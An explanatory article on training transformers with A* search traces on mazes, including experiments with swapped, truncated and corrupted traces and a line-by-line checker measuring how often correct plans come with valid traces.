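# Training transformers on corrupted, swapped or unrelated search traces

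## Mazes, A* search and the traces a model learns to write

Search-trace training teaches a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to solve planning problems. Researchers run a classical search algorithm on many problems, log every step it takes, and train the network to write such a log before its answer. The log is one kind of trace, which means the tokens a model writes between a problem and its answer. Most of this work uses mazes, where the answer is a plan, a sequence of moves from a start cell to a goal cell.

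At Meta, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, found that models trained on search traces as well as mazes and plans solved new mazes more often than models trained on mazes and plans alone, by a wide margin when training data was scarce. At Arizona State University, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, paired every training maze with the trace of a different maze. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and much better on some types of maze, which casts doubt on the natural reading of the earlier result, that the traces had taught the models how to search. On synthetic arithmetic problems, however, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found that traces taken from other problems gave no advantage over having no trace.

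Large language models write long traces in ordinary prose before they answer. Users and safety researchers read these traces as accounts of how the model reached its answer, but no program can reliably check them step by step. A program can check the log of a search algorithm solving a maze, so researchers can use mazes to test whether a trace has to be correct, or even relevant, to be useful.

### Predicting one token at a time

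A transformer reads and writes tokens, which in a large language model are words or pieces of words. For their maze models, Valmeekam and colleagues took the design of a small open language model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens (words such as "wall" and "create", plus numbers) and trained the model from random weights on maze data only.

Each training example is one long sequence: the problem, then the trace, then the plan. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that does come next. If x stands for the problem, t for the tokens of the trace and p for the tokens of the plan, training minimises

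```
loss = − Σ log P(t_i | x, t_1 … t_(i−1))  −  Σ log P(p_j | x, t, p_1 … p_(j−1))
```

The left-hand sum covers the trace and the right-hand sum covers the plan. An answer-only model, trained on problems and plans without traces, has only the plan sum, with t removed. No term in the formula measures whether the trace is true. Trace and plan tokens have equal weight, but there are many more trace tokens. In the experiments of Lehnert and colleagues, answer-only models wrote sequences about a tenth as long as those of models that also wrote traces.

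The network writes each token with one forward pass, which sends numbers through a fixed stack of layers and produces probabilities for the next token. The chosen token is added to the sequence, and the next pass takes the whole sequence as input. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, which urges researchers to stop describing such tokens as thoughts, that this input differs from the previous one only by the added token.

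A written token is the only route by which a result from a transformer's late layers can get back into its early ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calculates upper bounds on how many serial steps, each needing the result of the last, a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest input each accepts, the bounds are 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest model examined and 11,662 for the largest. The bound grows with the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the sequence length, so a longer problem adds very little depth. A serial computation that exceeds the bound has to pass through written tokens.

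These are upper bounds. They don't show whether a model can use all its depth, or whether any particular maze is hard enough to need a trace.

### How A* finds a path

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route through a network of points. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael introduced it in 1968. In a maze, the points are the free cells, and each move up, down, left or right has length 1.

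The algorithm keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell n it stores g(n), the number of moves from the start along the best route found so far, and h(n), an estimate of the number of moves left to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the length of a whole route through n.

At first, only the start cell is on the open list. At each step, A* moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list. If that cell is the goal, the search ends, and A* recovers the plan by stepping back from each cell to the one that led to it. Otherwise, A* checks the cell's free neighbours. It adds each new neighbour to the open list with its own g and h. If a neighbour is already on the open list and the new route to it is shorter, A* lowers its g.

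For h, the maze experiments use the Manhattan distance,

```
h(n) = |x_n − x_goal| + |y_n − y_goal|
```

which is the number of moves the rest of the trip would take with no walls in the way. This estimate is "consistent": for neighbouring cells n and n′, h(n) is never more than the cost of moving from n to n′ plus h(n′). (One move changes the Manhattan distance by exactly 1, and one move costs 1.) A consistent estimate guarantees that A* returns a shortest path.

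### A worked maze

An example is a 3 by 3 maze with its start at (0,0), its goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0). The first number in each pair is the column and the second is the row.

```
         x=0     x=1     x=2
y=0     start    wall    goal
y=1       .       .       .
y=2       .       .       .
```

The start has g = 0 and h = 2, since the goal is two columns away. The wall blocks the direct path, so the only free neighbour is (0,1), with g = 1 and h = 3. Expanding (0,1) adds (0,2), with f = 2 + 4 = 6, and (1,1), with f = 2 + 2 = 4. A* expands (1,1) next, which adds (1,2) with f = 6 and (2,1) with f = 4. It then expands (2,1), which adds (2,2) with f = 6 and the goal with f = 4 + 0 = 4. The goal now has the lowest f of any open cell, so A* closes it and stops. It never expands the cells in the bottom row, which all have f = 6.

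Lehnert and colleagues log a search like this with one line for each addition to a list. The line "create x y cG cH" records that cell (x,y) has joined the open list, with its g value in place of G and its h value in place of H. The line "close x y cG cH" records that the cell has moved to the closed list. The letter c keeps costs apart from coordinates. Here is the complete training example for the small maze, leaving out the markers for the beginning and end of the sequence:

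```
PROBLEM
start 0 0   goal 2 0   wall 1 0

TRACE
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 1 2 c3 c3
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 2 c4 c2
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0

PLAN
plan 0 0
plan 0 1
plan 1 1
plan 2 1
plan 2 0
```

Each line of the trace is five tokens, so the full trace has 65 tokens. The plan has 15. A correct-trace model, trained on each problem with its own true trace, therefore makes 65 forward passes before producing the first token of the plan. An answer-only model generates the plan from its first pass. The Arizona State format is the same except that it omits the opening "create" line and begins by closing the start cell.

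Larger grids produce much longer and messier logs. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) prints a 25-line log for a path of only four moves across open floor. Three of the eight cells A* closes are not on the final path, because many cells in open space tie for the lowest f. A* can be set to break such ties in different ways. Lehnert and colleagues built one dataset in which it broke them at random, so a single maze could have several correct traces. In *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on complete logs produced traces averaging 1,538 tokens on 30 by 30 mazes.

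The Arizona State group counts a plan as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it is longer than the shortest path that A* finds. Plan accuracy is the share of test mazes for which the model produces a correct plan. In the small maze, a detour through the bottom row counts as correct even though it takes six moves instead of four. The group also tests its models on mazes from several generators, some of which produce mazes unlike any in the training data.

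### The same maze with another maze's trace

To build a swapped dataset, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the problems and left each problem with its own correct plan. Suppose the small maze draws the trace of another 3 by 3 maze, one that Lehnert and colleagues print in full, with its start at (0,2) and its goal at (1,0). The training example becomes:

```
PROBLEM
start 0 0   goal 2 0   wall 1 0

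TRACE (from the other maze)
create 0 2 c0 c3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
close  1 0 c3 c0

PLAN
plan 0 0
plan 0 1
plan 1 1
plan 2 1
plan 2 0
```

This trace correctly records a search of its own maze, but it is wrong for the small maze from the first line. It starts in the wrong corner, its h values measure the distance to the wrong cell, and it ends by closing (1,0), which is a wall in the small maze. Some of the cells it names do lie on the correct path, but that is hard to avoid in a grid of only nine cells, compared with 900 in the grids used in the Arizona State experiments.

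A model trained on such data is a swapped-trace model. Because the shuffle is random, the model can't predict from the maze which trace will follow. The best it can do on the trace half of the loss is to write a plausible log of a search in some maze or other. The trace also carries no information about the plan, which depends only on the maze, so an ideal learner would ignore the trace's content when writing the plan. Swapped traces should therefore not help the model plan, which makes the maze results surprising.

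### Other ways to damage a trace

Swapping is one of several ways to corrupt traces, and they destroy very different amounts of information. Su and colleagues, also at Meta, dropped steps to try to make a model faster, but what remained of each trace was still correct. Of their four levels of dropping, the mildest removes every "close" line, the second also removes the cost tokens, the third also removes a random 30% of the "create" lines, and the harshest removes the whole trace. They drew a new level each time an example came up, so the same maze could appear with different versions of its trace.

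Altering values is a subtler form of corruption. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted solutions to school-level word problems with six kinds of mistake that a small language model had actually made: a miscalculation, a made-up number, a wrong operator, a correct number in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. In one problem, the correct last step is 12 × 3 / 2 = 18 students, and changing the operator makes it 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. When the error falls early in a solution, a script carries the wrong value through the later lines so that they remain consistent with the mistake.

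Puduppully and colleagues tried swapping on arithmetic problems. They also shuffled tokens, replacing the opening sentences of a trace with a single block of the same tokens in random order and leaving the remaining sentences intact. The block is unreadable, but it still contains the names and numbers the model needs.

Filler is the most extreme substitute for a real trace, since a row of dots carries no information about any problem. It can still help, because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. In a review of earlier work, Puduppully and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens worked almost as well as written steps on a task whose steps can run in parallel. Filler did not appear to replace steps that must run in series. Puduppully and colleagues place swapped traces between filler and a real derivation.

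The table shows the opening of the small maze's trace after each kind of damage. The experiments on altered and shuffled traces used arithmetic, so those two rows show maze equivalents.

| Damage | How the trace might begin | What still relates to the problem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps dropped | create 0 0, create 0 1, create 0 2 … | True steps, with gaps | Su and colleagues |
| Values altered | create 0 0 c0 c2, close 0 0 c0 c2, create 0 1 c3 c3 … | Mostly true steps, with an error that spreads | Misra and colleagues |
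| Tokens shuffled | c2 0 close 0 c0 0 create c2 0 c0 … | The right cells and numbers, out of order | Puduppully and colleagues |
| Traces swapped | create 0 2 c0 c3, close 0 2 c0 c3 … | Nothing, though the format is right | Valmeekam and colleagues; Puduppully and colleagues |
| Filler | . . . . . . . . | Nothing | Pfau and colleagues |

How to interpret any such experiment also depends on whether the answers were changed, and whether the changes were made before or after training. The swapped datasets always keep the correct answer, whereas Misra and colleagues tried wrong traces with wrong answers, wrong traces with right answers, and right traces with wrong answers. Everything in the table changes the training data. Other researchers have instead altered a trace that a trained model had already written, or put faulty worked examples in its prompt. These tests show how a trained model uses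 a trace, and their results can differ from those of tests that change its training.

### Four questions about a trace

Discussions of traces often run together four questions that need separate evidence.

Researchers can test whether traces improve accuracy without reading them, by training models that differ only in the traces they learn from and counting correct answers. Comparing a model trained on swapped traces with one trained only on answers shows whether an irrelevant trace is better than none. Comparing it with a model trained on correct traces shows whether the content of the trace adds anything.

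A trace is valid if a program checks each step against the problem and finds no errors. A single error makes the whole trace invalid. For example, if a model solving the small maze wrote "create 1 0 c1 c1" after its first "close" line, the trace would be invalid because 1 0 is a wall cell, even if every other line and the plan were right. A set of traces with a low validity score can therefore be mostly nonsense or mostly correct.

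A trace is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer, and neither accuracy nor validity establishes this. A model might work out the path inside its layers while also writing a flawless A* log that its plan never draws on, in which case the trace would be valid but unfaithful. A trace could also be faithful but invalid, if the model ran a muddled search and logged it accurately. Telling such cases apart requires intervening on the trace or looking inside the network, and Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure faithfulness. A swapped-trace model is a partial exception. Its trace describes a search in a different maze, so whatever the tokens do for the model, they cannot, read as an A* log, be a record of how it solved this one.

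Kambhampati and colleagues make the same point about DeepSeek's R1, a large reasoning model that sometimes writes "aha" partway through a trace. R1's developers presented this as a striking sign of what the model had learned. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" marks a change of inner state, while the model's next forward pass differs only by one more token in its input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as a report of a sudden realisation, but a weaker reason to call it uninformative, since something in the preceding text led the network to produce it and later passes can use that same text.

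Whether a person can learn from a trace depends on the reader as well as the model, and traces that are easier to understand can improve accuracy less. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained language models on several kinds of trace and asked people to rate them. Traces from R1 raised accuracy most, but people rated them lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness and found them the most tiring to follow. Correct traces generated by an algorithm were the easiest to understand and improved the models least. The faithfulness scores reflect readers' impressions, and a reader can find a trace convincing without access to the computation behind it.

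## Search traces as training data, 2022 to early 2025

The maze experiments grew out of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. When the expert is an algorithm, its intermediate steps are also available, but behavioural cloning does not use them. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on those steps as well.

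### Copying the procedure

Their maze expert used breadth-first search, which spreads out from the start one layer of cells at a time until it reaches the goal, then steps back along the route to find the best first move. They recorded each search as a series of grids showing which cells it had reached or stepped back through. The network learned to produce these grids in order, followed by the move. On mazes with new layouts it scored 100%, while a network trained by behavioural cloning scored 0%. The gain on a simulated robot task was much smaller, 83.9% against 78.2% for the best earlier method.

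Yang and colleagues described the method as learning "how and why" to act as well as what to do. In the mazes, the design of the network gives this reading some support. If s is the maze, x_0 to x_L are the grids and a is the move, the network computes

```
P(a, x | s) = P(a | x_L) · Π P(x_i | x_(i−1)) · P(x_0 | s)
```

The network chooses its move from the last grid alone, so any information it uses about the maze has to come through the recorded search. If it had been trained on another maze's grids, it would have had no basis for choosing the right move. The transformers in later studies can attend to the problem itself while they write the plan, so a correct plan is weaker evidence that the trace was useful.

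### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues trained models on whole plans instead of single moves, and on the "create" and "close" logs described above instead of grids. They trained their maze models from scratch, with between 15 million and 175 million parameters (adjustable weights). In one version of the data, A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had exactly one right output. Models trained on correct traces reproduced that output, which was often thousands of tokens long, for more than 90% of the test mazes. This is good evidence that a small transformer can learn to write A* logs.

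Answer-only models did nearly as well as the weakest correct-trace models when they had enough training data, but fell far behind with 100,000 examples or fewer. Su and colleagues report results on 30 by 30 mazes for 15-million-parameter models trained on 100,000 examples. With 64 attempts at each maze, the correct-trace model found a shortest path at least once in 93.3% of mazes and the answer-only model in 30.0%.

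Traces helped less in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked docks and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Adding traces raised the share of puzzles solved in the fewest moves from 86.8% to 90.8% at 45 million parameters, and from 90.0% to 93.2% at 175 million. When longer solutions also counted, the two 175-million-parameter models solved about the same share of puzzles (95.7% for the answer-only model and 95.2% for the model trained with traces).

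Lehnert and colleagues gave two reasons for the advantage of models that write traces. These models can do extra computation on demand, and their traces form a "grounded reasoning chain" that leads to the plan. They argued that answer-only models have to guess at direct correlations between problem and plan, many of them spurious. Comparing correct traces with no traces can't separate the two reasons, because a correct trace provides both the extra computation and the chain of reasoning.

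### Fewer steps than A*?

Lehnert and colleagues produced Searchformer by training their Sokoban model further on its own output. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 traces and plans. The shortest of these replaced the original A* example if it was shorter than that example and ended in an optimal plan. The researchers trained the model on the new data and ran the whole procedure three times. The share of puzzles solved optimally rose to 93.7%. On those puzzles, the traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s, and the researchers concluded that the model had found a more efficient way to search.

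Kambhampati and colleagues call this claim questionable if taken literally, because A* is provably optimal. With consistent estimates, it is also efficient in that any other algorithm that guarantees a shortest plan from the same estimates must expand every state whose f is below the length of that plan.

The proof doesn't quite settle the matter. Searchformer isn't guaranteed to find an optimal plan, and failed to find one for about 6% of puzzles even with 64 attempts. It might also have learned better estimates than those A* used. In Sokoban, Lehnert and colleagues had A* match each box to its closest dock and add up the Manhattan distances, which ignore walls. An algorithm with better estimates could search less and still find the shortest plan.

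The measurement is a bigger problem. Lehnert and colleagues counted search steps as tokens in the written trace, and their selection rule kept any short trace that ended in an optimal plan, without checking the steps. A trace that left out a necessary step would therefore count as a more efficient search. The result shows that the model could write less before giving an optimal plan, but not that the shorter traces recorded real searches. Valmeekam and colleagues later found that plan correctness and trace validity did not always match in the original Searchformer either.

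### Learning from failed searches

At about the same time, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Stanford, tried search traces on arithmetic in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one of their problems, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A solution is 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18.

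"Stream of Search" (2024) used 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 logs of attempts at Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The logs included dead ends, and only about 57% reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained from scratch on these logs solved 51.27% of new problems, slightly below the average for the programs it had learned from. A second model of the same design, trained on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems, solved only 25.73%, even though it had seen far more correct solutions.

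The clean solutions listed each operation and the numbers left after it, so both models wrote out steps and the baseline was not quite an answer-only model. The models differed in whether their training data included exploration and backtracking. The failed logs were uncorrupted records of real searches that didn't find the target.

Gandhi and colleagues said the model had learned an internal "world model" for search, because it had to work out the result of each operation itself, whereas a search program uses ordinary code for this. Their error counts partly support this claim. The model made about 2.2 arithmetic mistakes per log, but successful logs explored 75 states on average, and fewer than one log in a hundred contained a jump to a state the search had never reached. Further training that rewarded correct and short solutions raised accuracy to 56.5% and cut arithmetic mistakes to about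 0.7 per log. Models trained further, either on their own successful logs or with a reward, also solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original programs had failed to solve.

Countdown is a poor setting for testing whether the trace matters separately from the answer, because the trace contains the answer. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a correct route to the target appeared anywhere in the model's output. Giving the model another problem's trace would also remove the answer. In a maze, the plan comes after the trace, so researchers can change one without changing the other.

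### Shortened traces that worked better

Later in 2024, Su and colleagues trained Dualformer, whose four levels of trace dropping are described above. For the maze version, each training example kept its complete trace 45% of the time and lost all of it 5% of the time. Each of the three partial levels had a probability of one in six. The trained model could work with or without a trace, depending on whether the researchers started its output with "create" or "plan".

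Dualformer beat the matching model in both modes on 30 by 30 mazes. The percentages below count a maze as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so they are higher than a single attempt would give.

| Model | Trace written at test time | Found a shortest plan | Found any correct plan | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | No | 30.0% | 54.1% | – |
| Dualformer | No | 80.0% | 91.8% | – |
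| Correct-trace | Yes | 93.3% | 95.9% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer | Yes | 97.6% | 99.5% | 854 |

The two rows without traces are more surprising. Dualformer saw examples without a trace only 5% of the time in training, yet when it skipped the trace it did far better than a model trained only on such examples. Some of the benefit of training on traces must therefore persist when the model doesn't write one.

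Kambhampati and colleagues cite Dualformer as evidence that wrong traces can help, and describe the dropping as "destroying any trace semantics". Su and colleagues compare the shortened traces to the shortcuts people take when they think quickly. The small maze from the previous section shows what the mildest level leaves:

```
create 0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
create 1 2 c3 c3
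create 2 1 c3 c1
create 2 2 c4 c2
create 2 0 c4 c0
```

A program checking this as a run of A* would reject it, since no cell ever closes. But every line is true, and together the lines reveal the plan. The goal (2,0) is 4 moves from the start, its neighbour (2,1) is 3, (1,1) is 2 and (0,1) is 1, which gives the correct path in reverse. Removing the costs removes this shortcut, but the list of free cells still contains the whole path. Also removing 30% of the "create" lines usually deletes part of the path, though the remaining cells are all real.

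These traces are closer to summaries than to nonsense. Su and colleagues' tests of each level support this. A model trained on a mix of complete traces and traces without "close" lines found shortest plans for 97.5% of the 30 by 30 mazes, almost the same as the full Dualformer, so most of the gain in accuracy came with the mildest damage. Dualformer is good evidence that a model doesn't need the complete trace, but it provides little evidence about traces unrelated to the problem.

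Another of their tests gives more reason to doubt that such models learn to search. They trained a Dualformer on 20 by 20 mazes in which walls filled 30% to 50% of the cells. It solved all the new mazes they tried at 30%, 40% and 50%, but none at 10% or 20%. Su and colleagues suggested that the model couldn't generalise to the sparser mazes because their descriptions, which list the walls, were too short. Whatever the cause, the model had learned something much less general than A*, which solves the sparser mazes without any change.

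### Wrong steps in a prompt

Prompting, which involves no training, gave an earlier sign that content might matter less than people assumed. If a user shows a large language model a few problems solved with written steps before asking a new one, the model tends to write steps too and gets more answers right. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the steps in the examples to find out which features produced the gain. They tested a version of GPT-3 on 800 school-level word problems.

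In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The table shows how the steps changed and how accurate the model was on new problems.

| Steps in the examples | Working shown for Leah's problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4% |
| Correct | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Out of order | 74 appears as chocolates eaten, before the amounts each sister had | 23.1% |
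| Irrelevant | Patricia's hair: 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid steps kept about 73% of the improvement that valid steps gave over examples with no steps. Putting the steps out of order removed most of that improvement, and irrelevant steps made the model perform worse than it did with no steps. Wang and colleagues concluded that relevance and order mattered much more than validity.

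Even after seeing invalid examples, the model almost always wrote sound steps when it got the right answer. Wang and colleagues inferred that it had learned to reason during its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the output should take. A model trained from scratch starts without that ability, so the result doesn't predict how wrong traces would affect a maze model.

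The irrelevant condition also differs from a swapped maze dataset because its examples give wrong answers, while the swapped dataset keeps the correct plan. The steps about Patricia's hair, for instance, end by giving 21 as the answer to Leah's problem. Some of the fall to 11.0% may therefore come from these wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues kept the right numbers and answer but put them into an unrelated story, accuracy was 32.8%.

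### Scoring the plan and ignoring the trace

By early 2025, researchers had good evidence that search traces improved accuracy, but little evidence about why. For most of their models, Lehnert and colleagues scored only the plan, regardless of the trace before it, and Su and colleagues did the same. The exact-match test on mazes covered the trace but marked the whole output right or wrong, so a correct plan after a faulty trace counted as a failure. Gandhi and colleagues counted mistakes in their logs but did not report how many solved problems had error-free logs.

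At least one study checked traces more closely. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained transformers on logs of a procedure for solving logic puzzles and, according to Valmeekam and colleagues, compared the models' traces against that procedure. Their main aim was to show that transformers could solve the puzzles. None of the maze or Countdown studies reported how often a correct answer came with a valid trace, and none trained a model on problems paired with other problems' traces to see whether accuracy fell.

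## Checking the traces: how often correct plans come with valid steps, 2025

Valmeekam and colleagues filled the first of these gaps by writing a program that checks A* logs line by line and running it on the output of models trained on correct traces. They posted the study in May 2025, with Kaya Stechly as first author, and later repeated the main experiments with ten times as much training data. They published the expanded version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

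### The models and the mazes

The group borrowed the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model from Alibaba. Reducing the vocabulary cut the model from about 500 million parameters to about 380 million, still more than twice the size of Lehnert and colleagues' largest maze model. For the journal version, the group trained on 500,000 mazes, each a 30 by 30 grid. The models can handle 32,000 tokens at once, enough for very long logs.

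One correct-trace model was trained on mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, and another on "Searchformer-style" mazes, made with the method Lehnert and colleagues had used. The group tested both on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators, so four of the five test sets were out of distribution for each model.

| Generator | How it makes a maze | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | Walks at random from unvisited cells until it joins the existing maze, erasing any loops it makes | No |
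| Kruskal's algorithm | Removes random walls between regions that are not yet connected | No |
| Depth-first search (DFS) | Carves a path until it hits a dead end, then backs up and tries a new direction | No |
| Drunkard's Walk | Starts from solid wall and carves out every cell that a random walk visits | Yes |
| Searchformer-style | Turns a random 30% to 50% of cells into walls, then discards mazes that are unsolvable, too easy or repeated | Yes |

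The generators also produce different shapes. Kruskal's algorithm produces short connections and many dead ends, DFS produces long corridors with few branches, and Drunkard's Walk produces cave-like layouts with open chambers.

Loops in a maze matter for interpreting the results because they can create several routes between two cells that would otherwise have only one, apart from pointless detours. A model that makes a mistake in its trace then has more ways to reach a legal plan anyway.

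### What the checker looks for

The checker keeps its own open and closed lists and replays the trace on them. A trace passes if it reaches and closes the goal without a forbidden step. The table gives an example of each error in the 3 by 3 maze from earlier, with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0) and a wall at (1,0). The percentages are shares of all 5,000 test responses from each model.

| Result | Example in the small maze | Wilson-trained | Searchformer-style-trained |
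|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | "create 0 1 c1", with a cost missing | 35.76% | 31.12% |
| Closes a cell that is not on the open list | "close 2 1 c3 c1" straight after closing the start | 10.24% | 18.00% |
| Adds a wall cell | "create 1 0 c1 c1" | 2.98% | 3.34% |
| Adds a cell that is not next to the last closed cell | "create 2 2 c4 c2" straight after closing the start | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| Closes a cell twice | A second "close 0 0 c0 c2" | 0.04% | 0.24% |
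| Never closes the goal | The trace stops after "close 2 1 c3 c1" | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Plan does not match the trace | A faultless trace, then a plan through (1,0) | 8.24% | 6.72% |
| No error | The trace and plan printed earlier | 42.60% | 39.72% |

Each response appears in the table once. The checker tests the format first, so a malformed line anywhere puts the response in the top row, even if it has other errors. For the other errors, the checker records only the first, because one wrong step can make many later steps fail. For example, if a trace includes a step that wrongly adds a cell, every later step that uses that cell is also wrong.

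The checker may be too lenient. An earlier version of the study lists another error, closing a cell while a different open cell has a lower f. In the small maze, a model would make this error by closing (0,2), with f = 6, while (1,1) was still open with f = 4. Always closing the open cell with the lowest f is what separates A* from other ways of searching, but the journal version's breakdown has no category for breaking this rule, and its categories add up to 100%. Either this was never the first mistake in a trace from either model, or the checker no longer tested for it. The breakdown also has no category for a miscalculated cost. Some traces counted as valid could therefore be legal searches of the maze that are not quite correct runs of A*.

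### Validity among correct answers

When the Wilson-trained model solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes had a valid trace for 81.1% of the Searchformer-style mazes it solved. The other correct plans came after traces with at least one error, even though both models had trained only on correct traces.

The Searchformer-style-trained model's results on all five test sets do not follow a simple pattern.

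| Test mazes | Plan accuracy | Validity among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% |

Validity is lowest on the type of maze the model was trained on, so it can't depend only on how familiar a maze is. Loops are probably part of the explanation, since the two maze types that have them also have the lowest validity. A Kruskal maze has only one route to find, and a model that has lost track of the search will usually miss it.

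Validity also fell as mazes became longer, from 87.9% of correct answers to 51.8%. This could happen even if the error rate per line stayed the same, because a single bad line makes a trace invalid and longer traces have more lines. On 30 by 30 mazes, Su and colleagues' correct-trace model wrote about 1,500 tokens per trace, or roughly 300 lines. If each line had the same independent chance of an error, a validity of 81.1% at that length would mean one error in about 1,400 lines. At a constant error rate, validity would fall from 87.9% to 51.8% if traces became about five times as long. Real errors probably cluster, so these figures are rough, but they show how a model can copy A* almost perfectly line by line and still produce a large share of invalid traces.

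The percentages also vary a good deal between training runs. In an earlier version of the study, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes produced valid traces for 95.2% of its correct answers on Wilson mazes. A model trained on 500,000 did worse, at 79.0%, and solved fewer mazes. The journal version's figure of 97.7% comes from another model trained on 500,000.

Valmeekam and colleagues also retrained the Searchformer-style model from different random weights. Its published validity figures are 42.6% on Wilson mazes and 58.9% on Searchformer-style mazes. The table labels these figures as shares of correct answers, but they are probably shares of all test mazes, because in all five test sets they are just below plan accuracy, which was 43.3% on Wilson mazes and 64.9% on Searchformer-style mazes. Dividing by plan accuracy gives validity among correct answers of 98.4% on Wilson mazes and 90.8%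 on Searchformer-style mazes. If this reading is right, changing only the starting weights shifted validity on the model's own type of maze by almost ten points.

### Searchformer's own models

The Arizona State group also ran its checker on the models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained, which come in several sizes and have a different architecture. For each size, the group averaged results over five runs of 6,400 responses. At every size, a substantial number of responses had a correct plan after an invalid trace, so the finding extends beyond the Arizona State models. Errors in the training data can explain little of this, because fewer than 1% of the traces in Lehnert and colleagues' dataset contained any. Those errors were still enough to lead the Arizona State group to write its own version of A*.

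This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Searchformer-type models could reproduce A*'s output exactly for more than 90% of test mazes. If more than 90% of all responses match a correct log token for token, then the share of correct answers with valid traces must also be above 90%, or very close to it given the few faulty logs. But Lehnert and colleagues obtained that result on the data with fixed tie-breaking. When A* breaks ties and orders neighbouring cells at random, the model has to learn a range of possible logs and generate one token by token, which gives it more opportunities to mix up two correct searches.

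Other shortest-path models have produced cleaner traces. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), transformers trained on traces of graph searches reached near-perfect accuracy when they had enough data, and most of their traces were perfect too, whether they were trained on an efficient procedure or a roundabout one. So transformers trained on correct traces do not inevitably produce many correct answers with faulty steps. The share of such answers depends on the task, the amount of data and the difficulty of the problem. On arithmetic problems, for instance, Puduppully and colleagues found that 0.5% of correct answers to familiar problems had invalid traces, compared with 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems.

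### Is the correlation weak?

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the correlation between valid traces and correct plans as weak, or in an earlier version as "only a loose correlation". The figures they give for it are the shares of correct plans that have valid traces, but measuring the correlation also requires the shares for wrong plans. Suppose 81% of a model's correct plans have valid traces. If 81% of its wrong plans do too, the correlation is zero, and if none of them do, it is strong.

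The study does not report how often correct plans and valid traces occur together for the Searchformer-style-trained model, but its published figures are enough to calculate this. Multiplying plan accuracy by trace validity for each test set and adding the results gives about 1,933 responses with both a correct plan and a valid trace. The error breakdown gives 1,986 responses with error-free traces, so about 53 valid traces came before wrong plans. The numbers of correct and wrong plans with invalid traces follow by subtraction.

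| | Correct plan | Wrong plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,933 | 53 | 1,986 |
| Invalid trace | 303 | 2,711 | 3,014 |
| Total | 2,236 | 2,764 | 5,000 |

The trace was valid for 86% of the correct plans and 2% of the wrong ones. The plan was correct after 97% of the valid traces and 10% of the invalid ones.

The usual correlation coefficient for a two-by-two table is phi. It is 1 if the two properties always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. With a and b as the two cells in the top row, and c and d as the two below them,

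```
phi = (a·d − b·c) / √[ (a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d) ]
```

Phi is 0.86 for this table and about 0.95 for the Wilson-trained model, whose plan and trace disagreed in only about one response in 40. Both correlations are strong by ordinary standards.

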